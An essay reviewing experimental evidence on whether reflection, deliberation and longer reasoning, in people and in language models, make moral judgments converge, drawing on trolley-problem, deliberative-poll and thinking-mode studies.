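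Reviewers disagree about which replications failed. Pereira counts a 2014 follow-up by Paxton and two colleagues as a success, though the reported test covered only 17 people. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) cites the same follow-up as evidence that such effects are hard to replicate.

In *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, Byrd (2025) asked people about ten thought experiments from ethics and other parts of philosophy. Taking a reflection test beforehand made no difference to their answers. But people who considered the thought experiments first did better on the test, so perhaps philosophy makes people more reflective.

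### Did anybody think harder?

These failures could mean that reflection doesn't change moral judgments, or that a few puzzles don't make people reflect. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol compared five methods of inducing reflection in an experiment with 1,748 people and measured their effect with similar puzzles. Asking people to justify their answers and briefly training them on common errors both improved their scores, but making them wait before answering did not.

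*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* applied a method close to justification in three experiments with 48 moral dilemmas (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*). The researchers varied the dilemmas to separate how much people cared about consequences, how much they cared about moral norms, and whether they preferred to do nothing. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms and had no effect on the other two. This is nearly the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

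Another approach is to make reflection harder. In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave people a second task while they considered dilemmas, and found that it slowed their utilitarian judgments. In 2011, Suter and Hertwig found fewer utilitarian answers when people had to hurry. But later experiments on time pressure have variously found fewer utilitarian judgments, more of them, and no change. In some, the effect depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, says that selective citation has made the evidence for Greene's theory look more consistent than it is.

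Time to think may also matter in other kinds of moral choice. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them, and could then pay to punish the partner. People who had to hurry were less willing to punish a partner for exploiting them, and people who had to pause and deliberate were more willing. Longer thought seems to have led people to enforce a fairness norm at their own expense. But the result is weak evidence about whether longer thought makes people's values converge, because people who agree that exploitation is wrong may still differ over whether to pay to punish it.

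Paxton and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the quality of an argument. In their second experiment, people read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to think. Argument quality probably wouldn't matter if people responded only to emotion or social pressure, so this is some evidence that people can reason about morality. It doesn't show that they would converge, because a strong argument on the other side might have moved them back.

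### Reasoning that strengthens both sides

Inducing reflection has had little reliable effect, but people who tend to be reflective, as measured by the bat-and-ball puzzles, are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, asked whether this was because they cared more about consequences or less about the rule against harming people. An ordinary dilemma can't distinguish these explanations, since either would make someone more willing to accept the sacrifice.

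They separated the two by using pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each pair, the harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other it does more harm than good. Let U be the probability that a person decides by the consequences, and D the probability that they follow the rule against harm when they don't decide by the consequences. Then the probability that they reject the harmful act is

- (1 − U) × D when it would do more good than harm;
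- U + (1 − U) × D when it would do more harm than good.

Suppose Eric has U = 0.2 and D = 0.5. He rejects harmful acts 40% of the time when they would do more good than harm and 60% of the time when they wouldn't. If Jane has U = 0.5 and D = 0.8, she rejects them 40% and 90% of the time. Jane is more sensitive than Eric both to consequences and to the rule, but they would look identical in a test that used only cases like the footbridge.

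Byrd and Conway found that performance on arithmetic puzzles predicted only U, while performance on logic problems predicted both U and D. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*, Byrd suggests that utilitarian answers may result from the influence of mathematical information rather than from reflection in general. If careful reasoners take both utilitarian and deontological considerations more seriously, reasoning may make the conflict between them clearer without showing how to resolve it.

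Gouiran and Cova point out another problem with the link between reflection and utilitarianism. Utilitarians think shoving the man is required, not just permissible. In studies by Royzman and colleagues, people who scored higher on the reflection test were more likely to say the sacrifice was permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They were no more likely to say it was required (−0.03 and −0.13).

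This could reduce disagreement in a way that neither side of the trolley debate intended. If everyone concluded that both choices were permissible, one person could shove the man and another refuse without either thinking the other had done wrong. But Gouiran and Cova found, in two studies with 455 and 428 people, that reflective people also tended to be more lenient about clear, minor wrongs. Their tolerance may therefore come partly from temperament rather than from reasoning about the footbridge case.

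### Philosophers and the order of cases

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for path dependence in professional philosophers, other academics, and people outside universities. Each person judged a case like the bystander at the switch and a case like the footbridge, in either order. People who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers, including specialists in ethics, as much as everyone else.

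After judging the cases, the philosophers said whether they accepted various general principles, including that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This principle is a common explanation of why shoving the man is worse than turning the trolley. Whether they accepted it depended partly on the order in which they had seen the cases. The method of reflective equilibrium involves fitting principles to judgments about cases, and here doing so led people to different principles merely because they had seen the cases in a different order.

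A defender of the philosophers could say that the first case taught them something. Someone who has just thought about shoving a man to his death may notice a feature of the switch case that they would otherwise have missed. This can explain why people judge a case differently depending on what came before it. It can't explain why they accepted different principles at the end, when everyone had seen both cases. For an ideal reasoner who learns A and B,

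P(principle | A, then B) = P(principle | B, then A).

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then asked whether more thought would help. They again used trolley cases, along with a version of a problem about a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme can also be described as one in which 400 people will die. In Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 study, 72% of people chose the first programme when the wording was about lives saved, but only 22% did when it was about deaths.

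Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were at least as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the trolley problem, who had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, or who were experts on the issue.

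This result should not be dismissed as one more fragile finding in psychology. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that the effects of subtle cues in a person's surroundings have mostly disappeared, while the effects of how someone describes a case have held up, although both once seemed to show that human judgment was equally unstable. Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* reports a similarly sharp difference in replication rates between types of study in experimental philosophy.

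These findings fit Wei Dai's worry about the order of arguments, but a defender of the shortfall view can fairly call the inconsistent choices mistakes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so anyone who prefers the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other has contradicted themselves. A better reasoner would notice the contradiction, but it is less clear how they would resolve it, because recognising that the two descriptions are equivalent doesn't tell you whether to take the gamble.

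In the 2015 experiment, more time to reflect didn't reduce the effect of the order in which philosophers saw the two cases, but Isler and colleagues' results suggest that waiting may not have made them think better. The comparison with experts is harder to dismiss, since some of them had spent years on these issues, but they were still answering a questionnaire. A philosopher writing a book about the trolley problem would spend months comparing the two cases. No one has tested whether people who do that after starting from different cases end up with the same principle.

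### Good with numbers, divided about guns

The shortfall view gives us reason to hope that better reasoning would at least settle disputes about facts. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found that it might make some of them worse. They gave Americans a table of made-up results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
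|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In this trial the cream did harm. About 75% of the patients who used it improved (223 out of 298), compared with about 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). It is easy to conclude that the cream works, because far more patients improved with it than without it, but many more patients used it. People who were better with numbers were more likely to see that the cream did harm.

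Other people saw the same kind of table with labels about a ban on carrying concealed handguns and whether crime rose or fell. Their answers divided along political lines and were less accurate. Kahan and colleagues found that this division was wider among people who were good with numbers. They think such people used their skill selectively. For example, a supporter of gun control has a reason to check the percentages if crime seems to have risen after the ban, but may stop at the first impression if crime seems to have fallen.

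Extra reasoning ability can therefore increase disagreement if people stop reasoning when they reach an answer they like. Such disagreement is still a shortfall of computation, because everyone who worked out both percentages would get the same result. The experiment compared people who were already good with numbers to people who weren't, rather than making anyone think for longer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about politics.

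Researchers have repeated the experiment several times, including in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), with mixed results. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. So I would not rely on the claim that skilled reasoners are more polarised. But if the 2023 result is right, skill with numbers didn't protect people from political bias either.

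### Not knowing who you are

Some experiments change how people think rather than how long. Rawls proposed that we choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, as if we didn't know our place in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied a version of this to individual moral choices. In the footbridge case, you imagine that you have an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. If nobody shoves the man off the footbridge, your chance of dying is 5/6, and if somebody does, it is 1/6. You say what you would want to happen, then judge whether shoving him is acceptable.

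People who first did this exercise later made more utilitarian choices about the trolley problem, a medical dilemma and driverless cars, and were more likely to direct a real donation to the more effective of two charities. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective was enough to produce these effects.

This is a shift in the average, which could leave people more divided on a question like the footbridge, as in the example of 20% and 40% above. A later study gives better evidence of convergence. During the Covid pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked whether doctors who were short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants tended to say no. When people first considered which policy they would want if they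 didn't know their own age, the older ones came to favour saving the young, and the self-serving difference disappeared. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 confirmed the result.

This fits the shortfall view well. Most people would agree that their own age shouldn't determine who gets a ventilator, so the exercise helped the older participants apply a standard they probably already held.

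It is less clear that everyone should use the veil to settle other disputes. From behind the veil, your chance of dying is 5/6 if the five die and 1/6 if the one dies, and this is the same for Foot's judge, the bystander at the switch and the footbridge. Foot and Thomson thought these cases differed because of what the agent does to the person who dies, and the veil removes that difference. People who all adopt the veil may agree more, but only because the procedure already favours one side.

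Jane and Eric would have a similar problem. Jane might ask Eric to choose farming laws as if he had an equal chance of being any of the humans or hens affected. There are so many hens that he would probably ban cramped cages and much else. Eric could reply that hens don't belong behind the veil, or that a hen's life matters less than a human's. They would then be back to arguing about how much a hen's interests count.

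### Teaching students about meat

None of the experiments described so far gave people more than a few minutes to think. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, the share of campus purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% among the others. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during the two months of monitoring.

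The students' opinions changed too. In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had 730 students read James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism and discuss it. The table shows the share of students in each study, p, who agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, and the chance that two of them would disagree, 2p(1 − p).

| Students | Call it unethical | Chance that two disagree |
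|---|---|---|
| First study, studied charity | 29% | 41% |
| First study, studied meat | 43% | 49% |
| Second study, before the class | 37% | 47% |
| Second study, after the class | 54% | 50% |

The classes changed many students' minds and left the students slightly more divided as a group. The shortfall view could still be right, because a group that moves from 29% to 95% agreement with a claim has to pass through 50%, where it is most divided. If further study raised agreement to 80%, the chance that two students disagree would fall to 32%, but if agreement stayed near 54%, the students would remain about as divided as possible. We can't tell from a single class which would happen.

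The article or the discussion seems to have persuaded the students in the second study, rather than the sight of suffering animals. Half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms, and they were no more likely than the rest to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical. But the article argued only one side. Students who had spent the same week on a good defence of eating meat might have moved the other way, and Eric, who kept whichever principle about killing hens he heard first, would have reached a different conclusion in each class.

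## Experiments in which groups deliberate

The students who ate less meat after their ethics class had read an article arguing only one side. They might have ended up less divided if they had debated people who disagreed with them. Researchers have run many experiments on group discussion, but the results are easy to misread, because people can agree on a statement without agreeing about values.

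Suppose Jane and Eric sit on a committee that is writing a rule for hen farms, and they both sign it. A good argument may have changed Eric's mind. He may have compromised, accepting a rule he likes less than his own because he prefers it to no rule. If everyone else sided with Jane, he may have conformed to avoid being the odd one out. Or the rule may say that farmers must treat hens "humanely", which Jane takes to forbid slaughter and Eric does not.

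The shortfall view predicts that good reasons will persuade people. But compromise, conformity or vague wording could each lead Jane and Eric to sign the same rule even if no amount of reasoning would make them agree. To distinguish these from persuasion, experimenters have to ask people for their opinions again afterwards, in private. Someone who compromised will still prefer their own rule, and someone who conformed only in public will return to their old view. Even agreement in private might not come from good reasons, since Eric might sincerely come to share Jane's view just because he likes her, or the two might tick the same box on a questionnaire while understanding it differently.

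### Choosing a principle of justice

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about which principle people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever made people best off on average. Rawls thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which he called the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argued that no philosopher could work out alone what a varied group would decide, so they asked groups of five students to choose from four principles:

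- make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's principle);
- make the average income as high as possible (Harsanyi's);
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the standard version, the students studied the principles, passed a test on them and ranked them privately. They then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select a set of incomes, randomly assigned each student one of those incomes, and paid them accordingly. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters chose the set of incomes at random.

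Allard and Cova report in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality* that 25 of 29 groups in the first published study chose the highest average with a floor, and none chose Rawls's principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book adds groups from Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, then under communist rule. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78% chose a floor, ten chose the highest average alone and one chose Rawls's principle. One student said, "We won't let you starve to death," but added that anyone who wanted more would have to work for it.

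All 76 groups that had to decide unanimously and had no time limit reached a decision. The only groups that failed were seven in Warsaw, whose discussions the experimenters mistakenly stopped after five minutes. The students' private rankings show much less agreement than the group decisions, so the link between stopping early and failing to agree is weaker evidence for the shortfall view than it looks. The table gives the share of students who ranked each principle first, and the chance that two students picked at random would have different favourites. If pᵢ is the share who favour principle i, that chance is 1 − Σpᵢ².

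| When students ranked the principles | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with floor | Average with limited gap | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before studying them | 10% | 20% | 57% | 13% | 61% |
| After studying them | 7% | 26% | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| After the group's decision | 4% | 19% | 70% | 7% | 47% |

While studying the principles on their own, 29% of students changed their favourite, but the students as a whole disagreed about as much as before. Discussion reduced private disagreement but came nowhere near eliminating it. In 56 of the 76 unanimous groups, at least one member had compromised by accepting a principle other than the one they privately preferred.

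Some students may have changed their minds because of the arguments, but the floor was already the favourite, so conformity would have moved people in the same direction. Frohlich and Oppenheimer could rule out another explanation, that students were trying to please the experimenters. In some sessions the experimenters imposed a floor without discussion, and 25 of 50 students ranked that principle first both before and after.

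Even the groups that chose a floor disagreed about its height. Expressed as yearly incomes, their floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. The average was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each of the North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Groups whose members were more in favour of redistribution set higher floors, and this attitude explained 44% of the variation. The principle the groups had agreed on did not specify the height, so they set it according to the values they had brought with them.

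The students' agreement may also depend partly on the veil of ignorance. Allard and Cova cite a 2013 study in which impartial spectators, who had nothing at stake, made more egalitarian choices on average than people behind the veil.

### Two minutes on abortion

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, had audiences at two public events discuss harder questions. In Buenos Aires, 3,288 people judged four actions on a scale from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable):

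- a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception;
- parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family;
- a couple end a pregnancy in the 20th week, in a country where this is legal;
- researchers delete an AI program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to.

People first gave their own ratings and said how confident they were. Then, in groups of three, they had two minutes per question to agree on a shared rating, and wrote an X if they couldn't. Judging from the numbers of participants in the analysis, about 73% of these discussions ended in agreement. Another 582 people in Vancouver discussed the AI question and one about choosing the genes of embryos.

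Groups with evenly spaced ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed more often than groups in which two members nearly agreed already, such as 0, 9 and 10. This suggests that people didn't simply join the majority. The member in the middle had the most influence on the group's rating, and groups were more likely to agree if that person was confident. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they acted as mediators.

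This looks more like compromise than discovery. If the members were working out the answer, we would expect the person with the best argument to have the most influence, whatever their rating. It would be a strange coincidence if the person in the middle had the best argument on questions as different as abortion and incest.

The Buenos Aires participants also gave private ratings afterwards, which the Vancouver participants did not have time to do. These ratings show that the discussions changed some minds. About 46% of people with extreme views changed their rating after talking, compared with 13% of people in a separate experiment who rated the cases twice without any discussion. In groups that agreed, but not in those that didn't, the final private rating of a member at one end of the group's range of views depended partly on where the member at the other end had started.

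Yet private opinions across the whole audience didn't converge. The standard deviation of the ratings fell slightly on the question about parents who smothered their baby, from 3.7 to 3.5, but rose by 0.3 on each of the other three questions. On abortion it rose from 3.9 to 4.2, so the typical gap between two people grew from about 5.5 points to 5.9.

This can happen even when the members of each group move closer together, because

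total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages.

Suppose three people start at 2, 4 and 6 and all end at 2, while another three start at 4, 6 and 8 and all end at 8. Each group now agrees internally, but the standard deviation across all six people has risen from 1.9 to 3. The groups in Buenos Aires may have moved apart in a similar but milder way. For example, if a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 agrees on 9, its average rises from 6.3 to 9, near the top of the scale.

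### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie saw something close to this imaginary case in Colorado. They brought together 63 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group came from a single city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. Members of the same group also came to agree more with one another. The same changes appeared in anonymous answers afterwards, so people weren't just saying what the rest of their group wanted to hear.

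The result is weak evidence against the shortfall view because the groups in both cities reasoned from a biased sample of arguments. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments anyone can think of will be liberal ones, so each member hears new reasons for what they already believed and few reasons against it. A fairer test would mix the groups and give everyone the arguments on both sides.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time and good information. The organisers recruit a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and assign them at random to small groups with a moderator. The groups also question a panel of experts. Participants fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating, so the polls measure private opinion.

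Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a poll in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, the participants ate with their small groups and rated proposals on these issues from 0 to 10. A control group answered the same questions without attending. The discussions brought Republicans and Democrats closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

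Individuals may disagree as much as before even when the gap between two parties' averages shrinks, because people can move apart within each party. In 21 deliberative polls in several countries, opinions within a small group became less spread out about 60% of the times it discussed an issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average person changed their answer by about 0.2, but the standard deviation within a group fell by only 0.013 on average, so people ended up nearly as far apart as before. A group's average opinion became more extreme, moving away from the middle of the scale, only 45% of the time, so the Colorado result seems to depend on bringing together people who already agree.

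It is also hard to tell from a deliberative poll whether people changed their values or their beliefs about the facts. Lindell, who studies changes of opinion in deliberating groups, cites evidence that people who know less about an issue change their opinions more. This fits the shortfall view, but these people may have been learning what a policy would do rather than reconsidering what they cared about. Jane and Eric already agree on the facts about hens, so a briefing would probably change their minds less.

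### Reasons or company?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, cite a review of 80 papers in which about equal numbers found that deliberation increased polarization and that it reduced it. They argue that measures of spread miss an important difference in how opinions change. The spread might shrink by the same amount whether everyone drifts towards the average, as people who conform would do, or some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics.

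Goyal and colleagues looked for such changes in two online deliberative polls about technology policy. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries took part in discussions, and 6,101 others only answered the survey twice. The survey-only group converged on 69 of the 71 questions, while those who deliberated converged on 43 and moved apart on 28. Without a control group, we might have credited the discussions with convergence that happened anyway. In a smaller poll in 2023, those who deliberated converged on 40 of 44 questions, typically by more than those who only answered the survey twice. So deliberation had different effects in the two polls, even though the same team ran both in much the same way.

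To measure how far people changed places, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order.

In the 2022 poll, τ was typically 0.25 for people who deliberated and 0.30 for people who didn't, so about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% among people who only answered the survey twice. The difference is small but probably real, since it appeared on nearly every question. Most of the reordering occurred even without discussion, perhaps because many people had no settled opinion.

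Goyal and colleagues had a language model score 6,232 statements from the transcripts of a third poll, of American students, and compared the scores with how each group's opinions changed. Groups moved towards the views their members expressed, and they moved further when members justified those views more. Even people who didn't speak on a topic moved with their group. The link with justification is some evidence of persuasion, because justification shouldn't have mattered if people only wanted to fit in. But a statement scored highly for justification if it included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid story can persuade people whether or not it is a good reason. The poll also had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of views they were already coming to hold.

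Reflection might even increase disagreement while conformity reduces it. *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023) starts from a model in which some people think fairness means equality and others think it means the largest total benefit. The model predicts that when people reflect on what is right, they will act less selfishly but move further apart, because each follows their own ideal more closely. Wanting to do what their peers do could bring them back together. If this is right, agreement reached through group discussion may hide a disagreement that the members would have discovered by thinking alone.

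### A statement that everyone can sign

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals. Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the top-ranked statement, and the machine revised it.

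People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. This shows that the machine is good at writing statements that people will endorse, as Tessler and colleagues trained it to do, but not that anyone changed their mind. Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their own positions before and after deliberating, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Members communicated only through written statements, so they probably felt less pressure to conform than they would have face to face. The rise in agreement is therefore better evidence of persuasion than the endorsements are, although some people might still have moved towards a view because they had just read that the group supported it.

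A machine that looks for statements everyone will endorse may favor vague ones, because they are easier to agree on. Sunstein has pointed out that people often agree on an abstraction, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires. Jane and Eric could both endorse "we should treat hens humanely" without either of them having changed their view.

People rated the machine's statements as clear, which is some evidence against vagueness, but two people can find a sentence clear and still read it differently. A better test would be to ask every member what the statement implies about particular cases. Jane and Eric could separately say whether "humanely" permits cramped cages, a roomy barn, or painless slaughter. If their answers were closer than before the discussion, the statement would reflect a real change in their views.

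Some philosophers would deny that compromise falls short of finding the answer. In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Arvan argues that people polarise partly because they think of moral truths as something to discover, and proposes instead that people create moral truths by negotiating compromises. If so, Jane and Eric might settle what is right by signing a rule that neither of them likes best. But the answer would then depend on who was negotiating. Students in Warsaw guaranteed the poor nearly twice as much as students in Manitoba did, and on this view both could be right.

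## Language models that reason longer before judging

An experimenter can't return Eric to the same starting point to test how another hour of thought would affect his view of hen farming. If she asks him, lets him think for an hour and asks again, he remembers his first answer and may want to stand by it. If she compares him with someone who had the extra hour from the start, the two people differ in more than thinking time.

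A language model avoids both problems. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, stay the same between conversations, and it has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone supplies it. An experimenter can ask the same model the same moral question hundreds of times and change only its reasoning budget.

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. With no reasoning budget, a model goes straight from the question to a verdict. Otherwise it first writes some reasoning, r, and then gives each verdict with probability

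P(verdict | question, r).

The model writes the reasoning r itself, so it receives no new information about the case. Any change in the verdict comes from the question and the weights, which makes the comparison a natural test of the view that disagreement about values is a shortfall of computation. But the weights also encode habits, such as deferring to experts or preferring a certain moral vocabulary, and a longer answer may give those habits more influence on the verdict.

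### A hundred cases with thinking off and on

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, questions about loyalty and purity, current policy disputes, and sets of cases that differed only in wording or in the people involved. Each model judged each scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on. Gemini's thinking can't be turned off completely, so Madur used its lowest setting instead. For each judgment, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose one of six labels for its moral framework.

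Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would if their verdicts were randomly shuffled. If half of all the verdicts are "permissible", two verdicts picked at random differ 50% of the time, so models that differ on 11% of scenarios have an α of 1 − 11/50, or 0.78.

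Over the whole set, reasoning made almost no difference to how much the models agreed (α was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on).

This average combines two opposite changes. With thinking off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, including that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley. They disagreed about the other 21. Only Gemini would push the stranger off the footbridge, and only Qwen objected to a case of animal research. They also split over an inheritance tax, desecrating a flag and consensual cannibalism. On these 21 scenarios, α was 0.08, close to chance, and rose to 0.23 with thinking on.

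Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on a disputed scenario with thinking off and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. This apparent support for the shortfall view is modest, and the 95% interval for the change in α (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. A separate test on the number of agreeing pairs gave p = 0.026, but Madur says this would not remain significant after correction for the study's many comparisons.

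Some of the rise could also come from how Madur selected the disputed scenarios, which are the ones on which the models disagreed with thinking off. If part of that disagreement was due to chance, it would shrink on a second run even with thinking still off, just as the students who do worst on one test tend to do better on the next. Repeating the thinking-off condition would show how large this effect is. It may be small, because within either mode a model's verdict varied across its three attempts on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, though those few may well be among the disputed ones.

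Thinking also created disagreement in four scenarios where the five models had been unanimous. In each, one model disagreed with the other four, and it was a different model each time. One dissenter creates four disagreeing pairs, so the four scenarios added 16, offsetting more than half of the roughly 27 pairs that thinking had removed from the disputed scenarios.

### New labels for old verdicts

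The models changed the framework they named more often than the verdict they gave.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

We would expect some of this difference because a model can choose among six frameworks but only two verdicts. The labels are also less stable, since even within one mode, a model named different frameworks across its three attempts on between 4 and 22 scenarios. Still, the pattern resembles the agreement among rival theories that Parfit hoped for, in which the verdict stays the same while the reason for it changes. If a model can change its label from "deontological" to "utilitarian" and keep its verdict, the framework it names probably didn't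 produce the verdict.

The clearest improvement came on ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in the people's nationality, wealth, age or similar traits. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts within three of the ten sets with thinking off and within one with thinking on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. If nationality is already irrelevant by a model's own standards, its verdicts should be the same across the cases, and reasoning could help it detect inconsistencies.

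But these changes involve only one or two sets, and some of the inconsistency may have been justified. In one set, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent for stealing food for children who hadn't eaten in two days, but not a middle-class professional who simply wasn't paying. Many people would draw the same distinction after long reflection.

Madur's study used only one thinking setting per model, so it can't show what happens as a model's reasoning gets longer. The settings weren't equivalent across models either, since Qwen wrote 80 times as much as Claude. Models that wrote more didn't always change more verdicts. GPT-5.5 changed six times as many as Gemini while writing about a sixth as much text.

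### Preferences that fit together

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether reasoning makes a single reasoner more consistent, a question we can ask before asking whether two reasoners converge. The test is a relative of the small-improvement argument. If you prefer A to B, and A⁺ is better than A in the respect that matters, you should also prefer A⁺ to B.

They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from worst to best. To invent an example, the worst version might give a farm's hens slightly larger cages and the best might give them open pasture. They then asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, such as one about a tax cut, 20 times each. If pₜ is the share of times a model chooses version t over the tax cut, a coherent model should satisfy

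p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The table shows how often six models passed with reasoning off and on. It also shows how often their choices had a statistically reliable upward trend, which is a different test.

| Model | Passed, off | Passed, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
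| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Five of the six models passed more often with reasoning on, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model more than doubled its score. With reasoning, it matched the full-sized model with reasoning and outperformed the full-sized model without it. So a good part of the small model's incoherence was due to a shortfall of computation.

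The last two columns suggest that some of the gain may have come from reasoning making some preferences more decisive without making them more sensitive to how good each option was. A model that chooses the hens over the tax cut every time, however little the hens get, has p₁ = p₂ = … = p₇ = 1 and passes because these probabilities never fall, even though they never rise. In all six models, fewer sets of choices showed a reliable upward trend with reasoning on.

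Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning helped little on religion and personal freedom, where models were already least coherent. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose only from 7% to 10% on religion, compared with 56% to 90% on life and species. They infer that reasoning brings out structure already present in a model's preferences but can't supply missing structure. That would fit a mixed view, in which what a reasoner already accepts settles some value questions and leaves others open. But only one of the 100 statements concerned religion and three personal freedom, so the contrast needs a much larger test.

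For the shortfall view to be right, more reasoning would have to make models agree with each other as well as make each one coherent. Two models could each become perfectly coherent and still rank hens and tax cuts differently.

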